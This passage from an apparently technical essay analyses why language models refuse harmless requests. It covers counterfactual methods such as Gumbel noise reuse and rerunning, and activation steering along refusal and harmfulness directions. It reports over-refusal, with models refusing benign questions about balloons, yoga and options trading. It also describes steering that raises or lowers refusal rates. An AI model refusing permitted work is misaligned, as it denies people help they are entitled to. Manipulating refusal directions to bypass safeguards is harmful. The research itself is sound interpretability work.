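Suppose that replacing "blow up" alone gets an answer, that rephrasing "How do I" alone also does, and that these are the only minimal edits. Any sufficient set must then include both phrases, so the model refused because of the combination. For "How do I blow up a grenade-shaped balloon?", suppose instead that the model answers only if both "blow up" and "grenade-shaped" are changed. Each phrase is then a sufficient set by itself, and the refusal has two independent reasons. In both examples, the full list of edits shows how the causes combine, which a single edit could not.

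The proof assumes a fixed set of features and a classifier that always gives the same verdict for the same input. A language model meets the second condition under greedy decoding. With sampling, the researcher would have to define the verdict by a cut-off, such as refusing more than half the time, and the list could change with that cut-off. The list would also depend on which replacement words the researcher allows. The result covers only the contrast between a verdict and its absence, so it applies to "Why did the model refuse rather than not refuse?" but not to "Why did it refuse rather than give partial help?"

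Even a complete list may be too long to be useful. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for classifiers trained on six datasets. Depending on the dataset, the average case had between 2 and 67 minimal changes and between about 2 and 59 minimal sufficient sets. If a refusal has dozens of sufficient sets, the critic is right that no single one is *the* reason.

Choosing a foil makes the question more manageable. If a user asks why the model refused her question but answered her friend's, which said "inflate" instead of "blow up", other edits that would have ended the refusal are irrelevant. For example, neither of them mentioned a birthday party, so its absence can't explain why they got different replies.

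## Whether this particular reply would have been different

Suppose a model samples its replies and refuses "How do I blow up a balloon?" on 40% of runs and "How do I inflate a balloon?" on 10% (both rates are invented). A user asks the "blow up" version once and is refused. Would she have got an answer if she had written "inflate"?

The model answers the edited question in 90% of all runs, but she is asking about a run that ended in a refusal. If the chance factors behind that refusal would also have made the model more likely to refuse the edited question, 90% is too high an estimate of the probability that it would have answered. Researchers disagree about whether chance factors can carry over like this in a language model, and their accounts give different probabilities for the same refusal.

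### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual have names: abduction (inferring the hidden factors), action (making the change) and prediction (working out the result). Abduction uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the observed reply and $u$ is the hidden factors, which for a sampled reply are the random numbers used to sample it. Running the model again on the edited request skips abduction, because it draws new random numbers.

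To apply the steps to the balloon question, we can treat the whole reply as a single choice between refusing and answering. Suppose also that the random numbers behind a run determine what the model would do with either wording. Runs then fall into four kinds. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses this division to show how little we can infer from the observed rates.

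| Reply to "blow up" | Reply to "inflate" | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal | $a$ |
| Refusal | Answer | $0.4 - a$ |
| Answer | Refusal | $0.1 - a$ |
| Answer | Answer | $0.5 + a$ |

The refusal rates determine every share except for the unknown $a$. Abduction rules out the last two rows, because the user got a refusal. Action changes "blow up" to "inflate". Prediction then asks how often the remaining runs would have given an answer:

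$$P(\text{would have answered} \mid \text{refused}) = \frac{0.4 - a}{0.4}$$

Since no share can be negative, $a$ lies between 0 and 0.1, so this probability lies between 0.75 and 1. Asking both questions thousands of times would give precise estimates of the rates but not of $a$, because each run shows the reply to only one wording. The drug trial discussed earlier had the same problem.

The range is this narrow only because the edit has a large effect. If the model refused both versions 40% of the time, $a$ could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

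### Reusing the random noise

One way to settle $a$ is to specify how the model draws its random choices. The Gumbel-max method adds a random number $g_v$ to the score $z_v$ of each possible token and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(z_v + g_v), \qquad P(g_v \le t) = e^{-e^{-t}}$$

The formula on the right defines the Gumbel distribution, from which the method draws each $g_v$ independently. The method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so nobody could tell from the replies that it was used. Because all the randomness is in the noise values, an experimenter can keep them, change the request, and compute what the model would have written.

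In the balloon example, the two options are refusing and answering, and the logarithms of their probabilities can serve as scores. The model refuses the "blow up" version when

$$\log 0.4 + g_R > \log 0.6 + g_A, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g_R - g_A > \log 1.5$$

By the same reasoning, the model refuses the "inflate" version when $g_R - g_A > \log 9$. The difference between two Gumbel values exceeds $\log c$ with probability $1/(1+c)$, which matches the refusal rates of 0.4 and 0.1. Noise that exceeds the higher threshold also exceeds the lower one, so whenever the model refuses "inflate", it would also refuse "blow up" with the same noise. That makes $a = 0.1$, and the chance that the edit would have produced an answer is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

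In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use a sampler that stores the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can later regenerate the same noise and apply it to a changed text. This takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. Once the noise is known, the outcome of each run under the changed text is fixed. The 0.75 then means that about three in four of the refusals would turn into answers, and rerunning them with the same noise shows which ones.

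Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer the noise afterwards from the reply. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. At each position in the observed reply, compute the scores $z_v$ from the request and the reply so far.
2. Draw a total for the token that was actually chosen, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$.
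3. Draw a total for every other token $v$, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $z_v$ and cut off at the chosen token's total, so that the chosen token still wins.
4. Subtract each token's score from its total to get its noise.
5. Generate a new reply under the changed conditions, adding this noise to the new scores. If the new reply is longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

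Many noise values fit the same reply, so this algorithm produces one possible counterfactual each time. Repeating it gives a distribution.

Keeping the noise fixed lets us attribute a difference in the output to the change we made. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the two stories stayed identical for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love at the end, whereas Lyra had lost everyone. Only the name had been changed, so it must have caused the difference.

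Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. They changed the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then regenerated sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre. The new sentences differed from the originals by roughly 10% to 15%. With fresh noise, the sentences would have changed anyway, which would have hidden the effect of the edit.

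The weak point is the choice of sampler, because other samplers can produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each score, and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But they chose a sampler that adds noise this way largely because models of human choice have long used it, and they acknowledge that there are alternatives.

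Both groups also appeal to a property called counterfactual stability. A change can turn the observed outcome into another one only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Switching to "inflate" multiplies the probability of an answer by 1.5 and that of a refusal by 0.25, so it can turn refusals into answers but never the reverse. With two outcomes, stability alone gives 0.75.

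Stability isn't enough when there are three possible outcomes, as one of Beckers's examples shows, relabeled here for refusals. Suppose one version of a request gets a refusal 30% of the time, partial help 40% and a full answer 30%. An edited version gets a refusal 40% of the time and a full answer 60%, but never partial help. If the original reply was partial help, the edited version could get either outcome without violating stability. Beckers sees no reason to depart from the ordinary rates of 40% and 60%, but the Gumbel-max method gives 35% and 65%. The five-point difference comes from the choice of sampler, not from information in the observed reply.

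### Sharing noise between tokens or between decisions

Real replies consist of many tokens, and reusing the noise token by token can preserve a token without preserving its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* with a text adventure in which a model picks numbered options. In one scene the model faces a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another it faces a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the noise from the bear scene makes "2" more likely in the lion scene, although the cautious choice there has a different number.

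A refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" has the same problem. The recovered noise favours "I'm" as the first token of the reply to the edited question, but that reply might turn out to be "I'm happy to help", which shares only its first word with the refusal.

Pona and colleagues instead classify the reply by its meaning, carry the hidden factors over at that level, and then pick a reply that fits the resulting category. For refusals, the categories could be refusing and answering, as in the balloon example, or they could also include partial help. This choice may affect the result, since too few categories hide differences and too many are hard to interpret. On three datasets, including short biographies and Reddit comments, this approach preserved the meaning of the original better than token-level noise did, as it was designed to. The experiments therefore support it as a way of keeping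 meaning constant, but they can't show that the model "would have" replied that way.

Pona and colleagues require that averaging the counterfactual over all runs of the original question give the ordinary refusal rate for the edited question. In the balloon example with shared noise, a quarter of the refusals remain refusals and no answers become refusals, which gives $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.10$, as required. Using 10% for every run, whatever the original reply was, also gives 0.10, so this requirement can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

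### Beckers's case for rerunning

Beckers thinks that the obvious estimate was right all along. For any edited request $x^*$ that differs from the original $x$, he argues that

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the reply would have been $y^*$ if the request had been $x^*$, given that the actual request $x$ got the reply $y$. The right side is how often $x^*$ gets the reply $y^*$ in ordinary use. The observed reply $y$ doesn't appear on the right, so the refusal the user received doesn't affect the probability, and her chance of an answer would have been 0.90.

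His argument starts from the rule that the outcome of a random process shows only what happened under the conditions that produced it. In a language model, the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it, including the whole request. Changing one word of the request therefore changes the conditions for every token in the reply, so we can't infer anything from the observed run about how the model would have replied to the changed request.

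Beckers argues that a model, as people normally understand it, consists of its probabilities, and that the sampler is an implementation detail. One objection is that computers don't make truly random choices, because they use generators whose output looks random but follows from a starting number, the seed. Beckers replies with an example in which the seed comes from the clock. If we held the seed fixed, "What would the reply have been with a different prompt?" could have a different answer from "What would it have been with a different prompt, on Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" Someone asking about the model doesn't want the answer to depend on the day. He adds that the Gumbel-max approach is inconsistent on this point, because it treats sampling details as essential but lets researchers substitute their own sampler.

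If Beckers is right, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy give the same probability for changes to the prompt: how often $x^*$ goes with a refusal in a log, how often the model refuses when an experimenter sends $x^*$, and how often it would have refused if the user had sent $x^*$. He stresses that the three claims still mean different things. The equality also requires $x^*$ to be everything the model reads. If a log leaves out system prompts, its refusal rate could mislead, because people who write "inflate" may be using different apps from people who write "blow up".

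The result doesn't remove Joshi and colleagues' doubts about counterfactual claims, because those doubts concern changes to a model's activations, and Beckers leaves changes inside the model to future work. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual about activations is well defined only once someone has specified which other variables stay fixed. They also ask whether researchers can build tasks in which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. Editing the prompt seems to be such a task if the model really runs on a Gumbel-max sampler, since the interventional answer is 0.90 and the answer with the noise held fixed is 0.75. Beckers could respond that the 0.75 is a fact about the sampler.

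He regards shared noise as a way of asking for a counterfactual reply that stays close to the original, which can be useful. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Gumbel Machine*. They take a student's essay, infer the noise that would have led a language model to write it, and reuse that noise while asking the model for a version that deserves a different score. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the new version follows the old one. Because students wrote the essays, there was no real noise to recover, yet the method still helped to keep the versions similar. Its success is therefore little evidence of what would have happened on a real run.

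Beckers's account has its own awkward consequence. If the user had sent exactly the same question, under his rule she would certainly have been refused, because that is what happened. But suppose she had added a space at the end, and that this doesn't change the model's probabilities. By his equation, she would have had a 60% chance of an answer. It is hard to believe that such a change would have made so much difference. Beckers can say that any new request means a new draw, much as a coin might have landed differently if tossed a second later. That view of chance is defensible, but it implies that she would probably have got an answer if she had added a space.

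### Which account suits an explanation

The example with the space suggests a test for the two accounts: how do they treat edits that do little or nothing? If the model refuses the original at rate $p$ and the edited version at rate $q$, rerunning gives a probability of $1-q$ that the edit would have produced an answer. Shared noise gives $1 - q/p$, or zero if $q$ is at least as large as $p$. For an original refusal rate of 40%, the results are:

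| Refusal rate after the edit | Rerunning | Shared noise | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The disagreement hardly matters when the edit has a large effect. Using "inflate" would probably have got the user an answer, because the probability is at least 0.75 on any assumption about the hidden factors. But when an edit lowers the refusal rate only from 40% to 30%, an answer is likely under rerunning and unlikely under shared noise.

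Beckers argues that shared noise is unsuitable for counterfactual explanations, because a good one pairs a small change in the request with a large change in the reply, whereas shared noise favours replies that resemble the original. Shared noise does give the lower figure in every row of the table. But in this two-outcome case it doesn't make good edits harder to find, since both accounts rank edits that reduce the refusal rate in the same order. It also gives zero to edits with no effect, as a measure used for explanation should.

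He sketches an alternative designed for explanations. It keeps only replies that differ greatly from the original, relative to the size of the edit, and that are at least as probable after the edit as the original reply was before it. He hasn't yet implemented it, and the balloon example suggests a problem. A useless edit that leaves the refusal rate at 40% would pass, because an answer is very different from a refusal and its probability of 0.6 is higher than the refusal's 0.4.

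Beckers also shows how to add stability to his own account by ruling out unstable outcomes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the balloon example, this leaves the chance of a refusal at 10% for runs that ended in a refusal and reduces it to zero for runs that ended in an answer. The average is $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, but the model refuses the edited question 10% of the time. This version fails the averaging check that shared noise and plain rerunning both pass.

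For most explanations of a refusal, reporting the refusal rates for both wordings seems better than choosing one counterfactual probability. A user who reads "The model refuses your wording 40% of the time and the other wording 10% of the time" can see how much depended on the wording and how much on luck. The researcher can get these figures by rerunning the original question as well as the edited one. If she reports only that the edited question gets an answer 90% of the time, she credits the edit with the 60% chance of an answer that the original already had.

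Shared noise is more useful when the question is about one run, such as whether the wording caused a particular customer's refusal. The choice of method then depends on what the researcher can access. Rerunning requires only the ability to send requests, though it may take many of them. With 100 runs, the estimate of a 10% refusal rate would have a standard error of three percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm requires the scores for every token in the vocabulary and control over how the model samples the new reply. Chatzi and colleagues' method requires control of the sampler before the original run, so it doesn't work for refusals from an ordinary chat service. Restarting with the same seed isn't always a substitute, because if the change comes partway through a reply, the new run would use the noise from the start of the old run instead of from the point of the change.

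An outsider can still calculate the 0.75, because the formula $1 - q/p$ uses only refusal rates. But she has to assume that the edit would never have turned an answer into a refusal. That is plausible for "inflate", but repeated queries can't confirm it.

### Temperature zero and imperfect repeats

Most of this disagreement disappears if the model doesn't sample. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature. The model divides its token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token takes nearly all the probability, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Running the edited question once then gives the counterfactual reply on either account.

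A researcher can't always explain a sampled refusal by setting the temperature to zero and trying again. If the model made a single choice between refusing, with probability 0.4, and answering, with probability 0.6, it would always answer at temperature zero, leaving no refusal to explain. Beckers treats different settings as in effect different models, so a result at one temperature need not hold at another.

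A deployed system may also give different replies to the same request. Beckers says only that temperature zero makes a model deterministic "at least approximately". One possible reason is that rounding errors can vary between runs, as in the training logs discussed earlier. When "I'm" and "Here" have almost equal scores as the first token, a tiny difference could determine whether the model refuses or answers. The provider may also have changed the model, its hidden instructions or its filters between runs.

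A researcher can check for this by sending the unchanged request several times, ideally alternating it with the edited one so that an update affects both. If the replies to the unchanged request vary, she has to compare refusal rates, as she would for a sampled model. If they agree, variation is less likely but not ruled out. Even after 20 independent repeats that all produce a refusal, the true rate of answers could be as high as about 14%, since a model with that rate would still refuse 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

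## Changing the model's internal activity

If a model refuses "How do I blow up a balloon?" but answers the same question with "inflate", the wording made the difference. The phrase may have led the model to classify the question as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal even though the model classified the question as harmless. The alarm model and the word-checking model differed similarly, and could not be distinguished by their replies. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher has to find the activations that encode whether the model classifies a question as dangerous, change them, and see whether the refusal changes too.

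### Computing a direction and steering along it

The usual method starts with two sets of requests, such as harmful ones ($D_1$) and harmless ones ($D_0$). The researcher runs them through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{p \in D_1} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{p \in D_0} h(p)$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with an average of $(3, 1)$ for the harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ for the harmless ones. Then $r = (2, -1)$. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction while the model processes a request:

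$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a harmless request whose activations were $(1, 2)$ would move to $(3, 1)$, the harmful average.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such averages from 128 requests of each kind and used separate requests to choose the best layer and position. Gemma 7B, one of the models they tested, would normally list three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked. After steering, it refused and called the information "dangerous and potentially harmful".

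Safety tuning teaches models to write such phrases in refusals, so the steering may have produced only a refusal and the words that usually come with one, without making the model judge yoga to be harmful. We can't tell from the way Arditi and colleagues computed the direction, because their harmful requests were also the ones that models refuse. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, the coordinates learned from that data won't separate them. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need requests that are either harmful or refused, but not both. Over-refused requests are an obvious choice because models refuse them even though they are harmless.

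### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, though later work has complicated this finding.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. One of their criteria was that adding the direction should make a model refuse harmless requests. They found whole cones of directions that affect refusal, each consisting of all the combinations

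$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of some perpendicular directions $b_i$, except the one in which every $\lambda_i$ is zero.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose one layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and the next layer replaces $b$ with $a + b$. The two start out perpendicular, but changing $a$ also changes the later value of $b$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected in later layers as well. They still found several refusal directions that met this stricter standard.

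In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model could not carry out, or that treated it as human. One direction came from over-refused requests. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

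Steering along these different directions still had similar effects on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues chose the test set's 100 harmless requests so that each model refused half of them before steering. Steering Gemma 2 9B raised its refusal rate on them to between 93% and 100%, whichever direction was used. Rates so close to the maximum would hide most differences between directions, but refusal rates on harmless and harmful requests also rose together at lower steering strengths. There was at least one exception, a Qwen model that refused only 47% of the harmless requests when steered along the direction for incomplete requests.

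The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Steering with the direction for requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. These directions may therefore be more useful for explaining why a model gave one kind of refusal rather than another than for explaining why it refused at all. When Joad and colleagues converted the activations into sparse coordinates, they found a core shared by all kinds of refusal and many coordinates specific to one or a few kinds.

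*What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) suggests why different steering directions can have such similar effects. The researchers compared the model's computation with and without steering, then kept the steered values on some connections between parts of the network and reset the rest to their unsteered values. Keeping about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. In two of their three models, they also computed steering directions by three different methods. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried the effect of one also carried the effects of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10%.

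Different directions can therefore act through much the same mechanism. A preliminary forum post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, reports two almost perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm in models with about nine billion weights. The post cautions that it can't yet show that the two have different underlying causes. Cheng and colleagues' results justify that caution.

### Separating a judgement of harm from a push to refuse

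Llama 3 refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an options trading strategy. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used refusals like this to test whether a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the user's text. The second is the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either position, so both could carry information about it.

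At each position, they computed the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused, harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered, harmless}})$$

Over-refused requests are harmless but refused, so they show whether each position tracks harmfulness or refusal. At the end of the user's text, their average score was negative, so they resembled the harmless requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, it was positive, at least in the later layers, so they resembled the refused ones. This pattern appeared in all three models tested. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also describes over-refused requests as lying among answered ones in activation space.

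The over-refused requests may resemble the harmless average at the first position partly because of a shared style. Zhao and colleagues took the over-refused requests from XSTest, and the harmless average included other XSTest requests that the model had answered. But a shared style should also have made the over-refused requests look harmless at the second position, where they instead resembled the refused requests.

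These comparisons show only associations. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and steered with both. In Llama 3, steering with the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering with the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

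Both directions cause refusals, so a refusal alone doesn't show which one produced it. To distinguish a judgement of harm from a push to refuse, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, steering should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model judge the request harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to decline.

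| Steering | Usual effect on a harmless request | Answer to the added question |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | The model refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | The model refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

The last column shows the results for Qwen2, and those for Llama 3 were similar. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to change the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". If that direction represented a judgement of harm, subtracting it should have made "No" more likely. The result makes more sense if the direction mainly affects whether the model uses negative or affirmative wording.

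A model can therefore refuse because it represents the request as harmful, or because something else pushes it towards refusing. In the three models tested, the second explanation fits the typical over-refusal better. To prevent over-refusals, developers need to correct the model's representation if it represents a harmless request as harmful, but if that representation is already correct, they need to make refusals depend more on it.

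However, Zhao and colleagues added the two directions in different places, which weakens the comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every token because adding it only before the question had almost no effect. A fairer test would try both directions in both places. They did part of this in a further experiment, computing directions at several token positions and adding each one only before the question. The direction from the end of the user's text changed the answers most, which supports their interpretation.

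The link between harm and refusal also varied between models. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harm may not always be enough to cause a refusal. They present their work as proof that harmfulness and refusal can be separate in a model, not as a full account of how models represent them.

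### Measuring the effect of a single word

Besides the vocabulary-wide scores described earlier, Zhang and colleagues ran a word-replacement experiment. They started with harmless requests that a model refused. To find the most influential word in each request, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the activations moved back along their refusal-related direction. Another language model then suggested a synonym with no harmful associations. The researchers gave the same rewritten requests to eight models.

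Replacing that one word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced a word that had little effect on the activations. This changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, which chance could explain.

Some of the synonyms changed what the request asked for. One automatic judge accepted 61% of the rewrites as the same request, and another accepted 79%. Among the rewrites that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. No human checked the meanings. Changing a single word can evidently affect refusals even when the meaning stays the same, but 16 points is a safer upper figure than 28.

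The main measure also counted a reply as a refusal if it stated a refusal and then helped anyway, so the synonym might have removed only an apology. This probably isn't the main explanation, because a second refusal classifier, trained differently, measured reductions of about the same size.

Zhang and colleagues computed their direction, as described earlier, from 96 prompts and 24 pairs of harmful-sounding and neutral words. For every prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the activations shift by some amount $D_{pw}$ between the neutral version and the harmful-sounding one. They split this shift into four parts:

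$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the average shift over all prompts and word pairs. $A_p$ is the average shift for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, and $B_w$ is the average shift for word pair $w$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $I_{pw}$ is whatever remains. The following example uses invented numbers and treats each shift as a single number instead of a long list of activations.

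| Prompt | Shift from "illegal" | Shift from "bomb" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a balloon? | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| How do I bake bread? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Here $\mu = 3$. The balloon question contributes $A = 4 - 3 = 1$, and "illegal" contributes $B = 4 - 3 = 1$. Adding these to $\mu$ gives an expected shift of 5 when "illegal" follows the balloon question. The actual shift is 6, so the interaction is 1. This means "illegal" has a larger effect after this question than we would expect from their separate contributions.

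In Qwen3.5-4B, at one of the two tokens just before the reply, the shared part made up 30% of the total squared size of the shifts. Differences between prompts made up 32%, differences between words 15%, and interactions 23%. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with $\mu$, so most harmful-sounding words moved the activations in much the same direction. The three exceptions, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal.

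A request's position along $\mu$ must depend on more than its bad words. XSTest has harmless and harmful requests that share the word "kill". When one harmless and one harmful request are drawn at random from the test set, the harmful one lies further along $\mu$ at least 94% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues took their readings just before the reply, close to where Zhao and colleagues found information about refusal rather than harm. Their direction may therefore combine several influences on refusal, including a judgement of harm and a more direct reaction to certain words. If so, we could infer from a high reading for the balloon question that the model was close to refusing, but not why.

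### Changing the dose

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether $\mu$ affects refusal or is only correlated with it. They added or subtracted a multiple $a$ of the average shift at the two tokens just before the reply. A dose of $a = 1$ equals the average shift that a harmful-sounding word causes, which helps keep the intervention within the model's normal range of activity.

In one test, they subtracted $a\mu$ from the version with the harmful-sounding word and added $a\mu$ to the neutral version. The difference between the two became

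$$\tilde{D}_{pw} = (1 - 2a)\,\mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Setting $a = 0.5$ removes the shared part and leaves everything else unchanged. In Qwen3.5-4B, this lowered refusals of the first version by 8.0 percentage points and raised refusals of the second by 8.6. The direction came from other prompts and other words, so it wasn't just fitted to these texts.

Almost any change to the activations might alter some replies by disrupting the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a random direction, scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by the same amount. The real direction shifted refusals by an average of 8.3 points the expected way, compared with −0.5 for the random one. A version of $\mu$ with its signs shuffled shifted them by 2.8. Across all eight models, larger doses had larger effects, while random directions of the same length shifted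 refusals by at most 2 points.

They also tested the direction at different strengths on 1,319 harmless but alarmingly worded requests from OR-Bench. Without any intervention, Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of them.

| Dose of $\mu$ | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| +1.5 | +6.2 |
| +1.0 | +5.3 |
| +0.5 | +2.4 |
| −0.5 | −2.9 |
| −3.0 | −21.5 |

The rate was already so high that positive doses could raise it only slightly. On 256 other harmless prompts, a dose of +0.5 raised refusals by 5.8 points. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems hardly changed at any dose, and it followed instructions no worse, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the change in refusals. These experiments give good evidence that changing the activations along $\mu$ changes how often this model refuses.

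### Whether the model itself uses the direction

A model's refusal to discuss yoga after steering is evidence that adding a direction can be sufficient for a refusal, but the model's ordinary refusals may come about in another way. A direction is necessary for a particular refusal if the model would not have refused without it. Cheng and colleagues' map of connections also concerns refusals that steering produced, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the same connections without steering.

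Joad and colleagues say they steer to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish that refusals pass through them. Zhang and colleagues come closer to showing that the model uses their direction. Words move the activations along it without any steering, and the size of that movement correlates with refusal. When they replaced a word with a synonym chosen from a model's own word scores, the requests that moved back furthest along the direction tended to show the largest drops in refusal (rank correlation 0.31 to 0.80, depending on the model).

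But even at a dose of −3, Qwen3.5-4B refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests, so the natural activity along $\mu$ at the two tokens was apparently not necessary for most of these refusals. In the same model, replacing one word with a synonym from the word scores cut refusals by 28 points, more than the largest dose did. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues used fewer requests and a different classifier for the synonyms, and some synonyms changed the meaning. Still, it suggests that a word can affect the reply by routes other than this direction at these two tokens.

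If the model still refuses after a direction is removed, that doesn't prove the direction played no part in the original refusal. Joad and colleagues cite research on features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones, and such a backup could cause the refusal after the removal. Similarly, if a request contains two words that are each enough to trigger a refusal, removing only one of them won't prevent it.

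A better test would change only the part of the activations that differs between two wordings. Let $\hat r$ be a refusal direction scaled to length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_i$ be the activations at the same layer for the "blow up" and "inflate" versions of the balloon question. The researcher runs the "blow up" version but gives it the other version's position along the direction:

$$h' = h_b + \big(\hat r \cdot h_i - \hat r \cdot h_b\big)\,\hat r$$

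Suppose the model refuses the "blow up" version 80% of the time and the "inflate" version 30% of the time, and this change lowers the rate for "blow up" to 45%. That removes 35 of the 50 percentage points between the two versions, so about 70% of the effect seems to pass through the direction. If the rate stays at 80%, either the model doesn't use the direction for this contrast or it has another way to produce the same effect. The researcher should also test the reverse, giving the "inflate" version the position of the "blow up" version, and repeat both tests with random directions.

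To find out whether the model refused because it judged the question dangerous, she could run the same test with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text. The "inflate" value should lower the refusal rate if "blow up" causes refusals by making the question seem dangerous, and leave it about the same if the phrase causes them without that judgement. This test assumes the harmfulness direction is a good measure of the model's judgement, and she could check this separately by asking the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" If replacing the value lowered refusals without making the model less likely to answer "Certainly", the direction would probably represent something besides harm.

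A single direction may not capture a model's whole judgement of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied considerably between categories of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for one category had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A researcher studying the balloon question should therefore compute the direction from requests about physical danger rather than from a mixture of unrelated harms.

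It is also uncertain how far these findings extend to the large models behind commercial assistants. Arditi and colleagues studied open models with up to 72 billion weights, but Zhang and colleagues used none larger than 27 billion. Zhao and colleagues used models with between seven and nine billion weights, as did Joad and colleagues.

These experiments also do not show when a model becomes sensitive to particular words. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding out by computing the word scores at several points during safety tuning.

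## Retraining with altered safety data

Models acquire their sensitivity to phrases such as "blow up" in training. A researcher can test a claim about how this happens by training the same base model twice. She changes one thing in the data $D$, keeps the rest the same, sends both versions the same requests, and compares their refusal rates:

$$P(y=1 \mid do(D := D_1)) - P(y=1 \mid do(D := D_2))$$

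The two models that gave different replies to the balloon question came from an experiment of this kind.

### Separating the apology from the reasons

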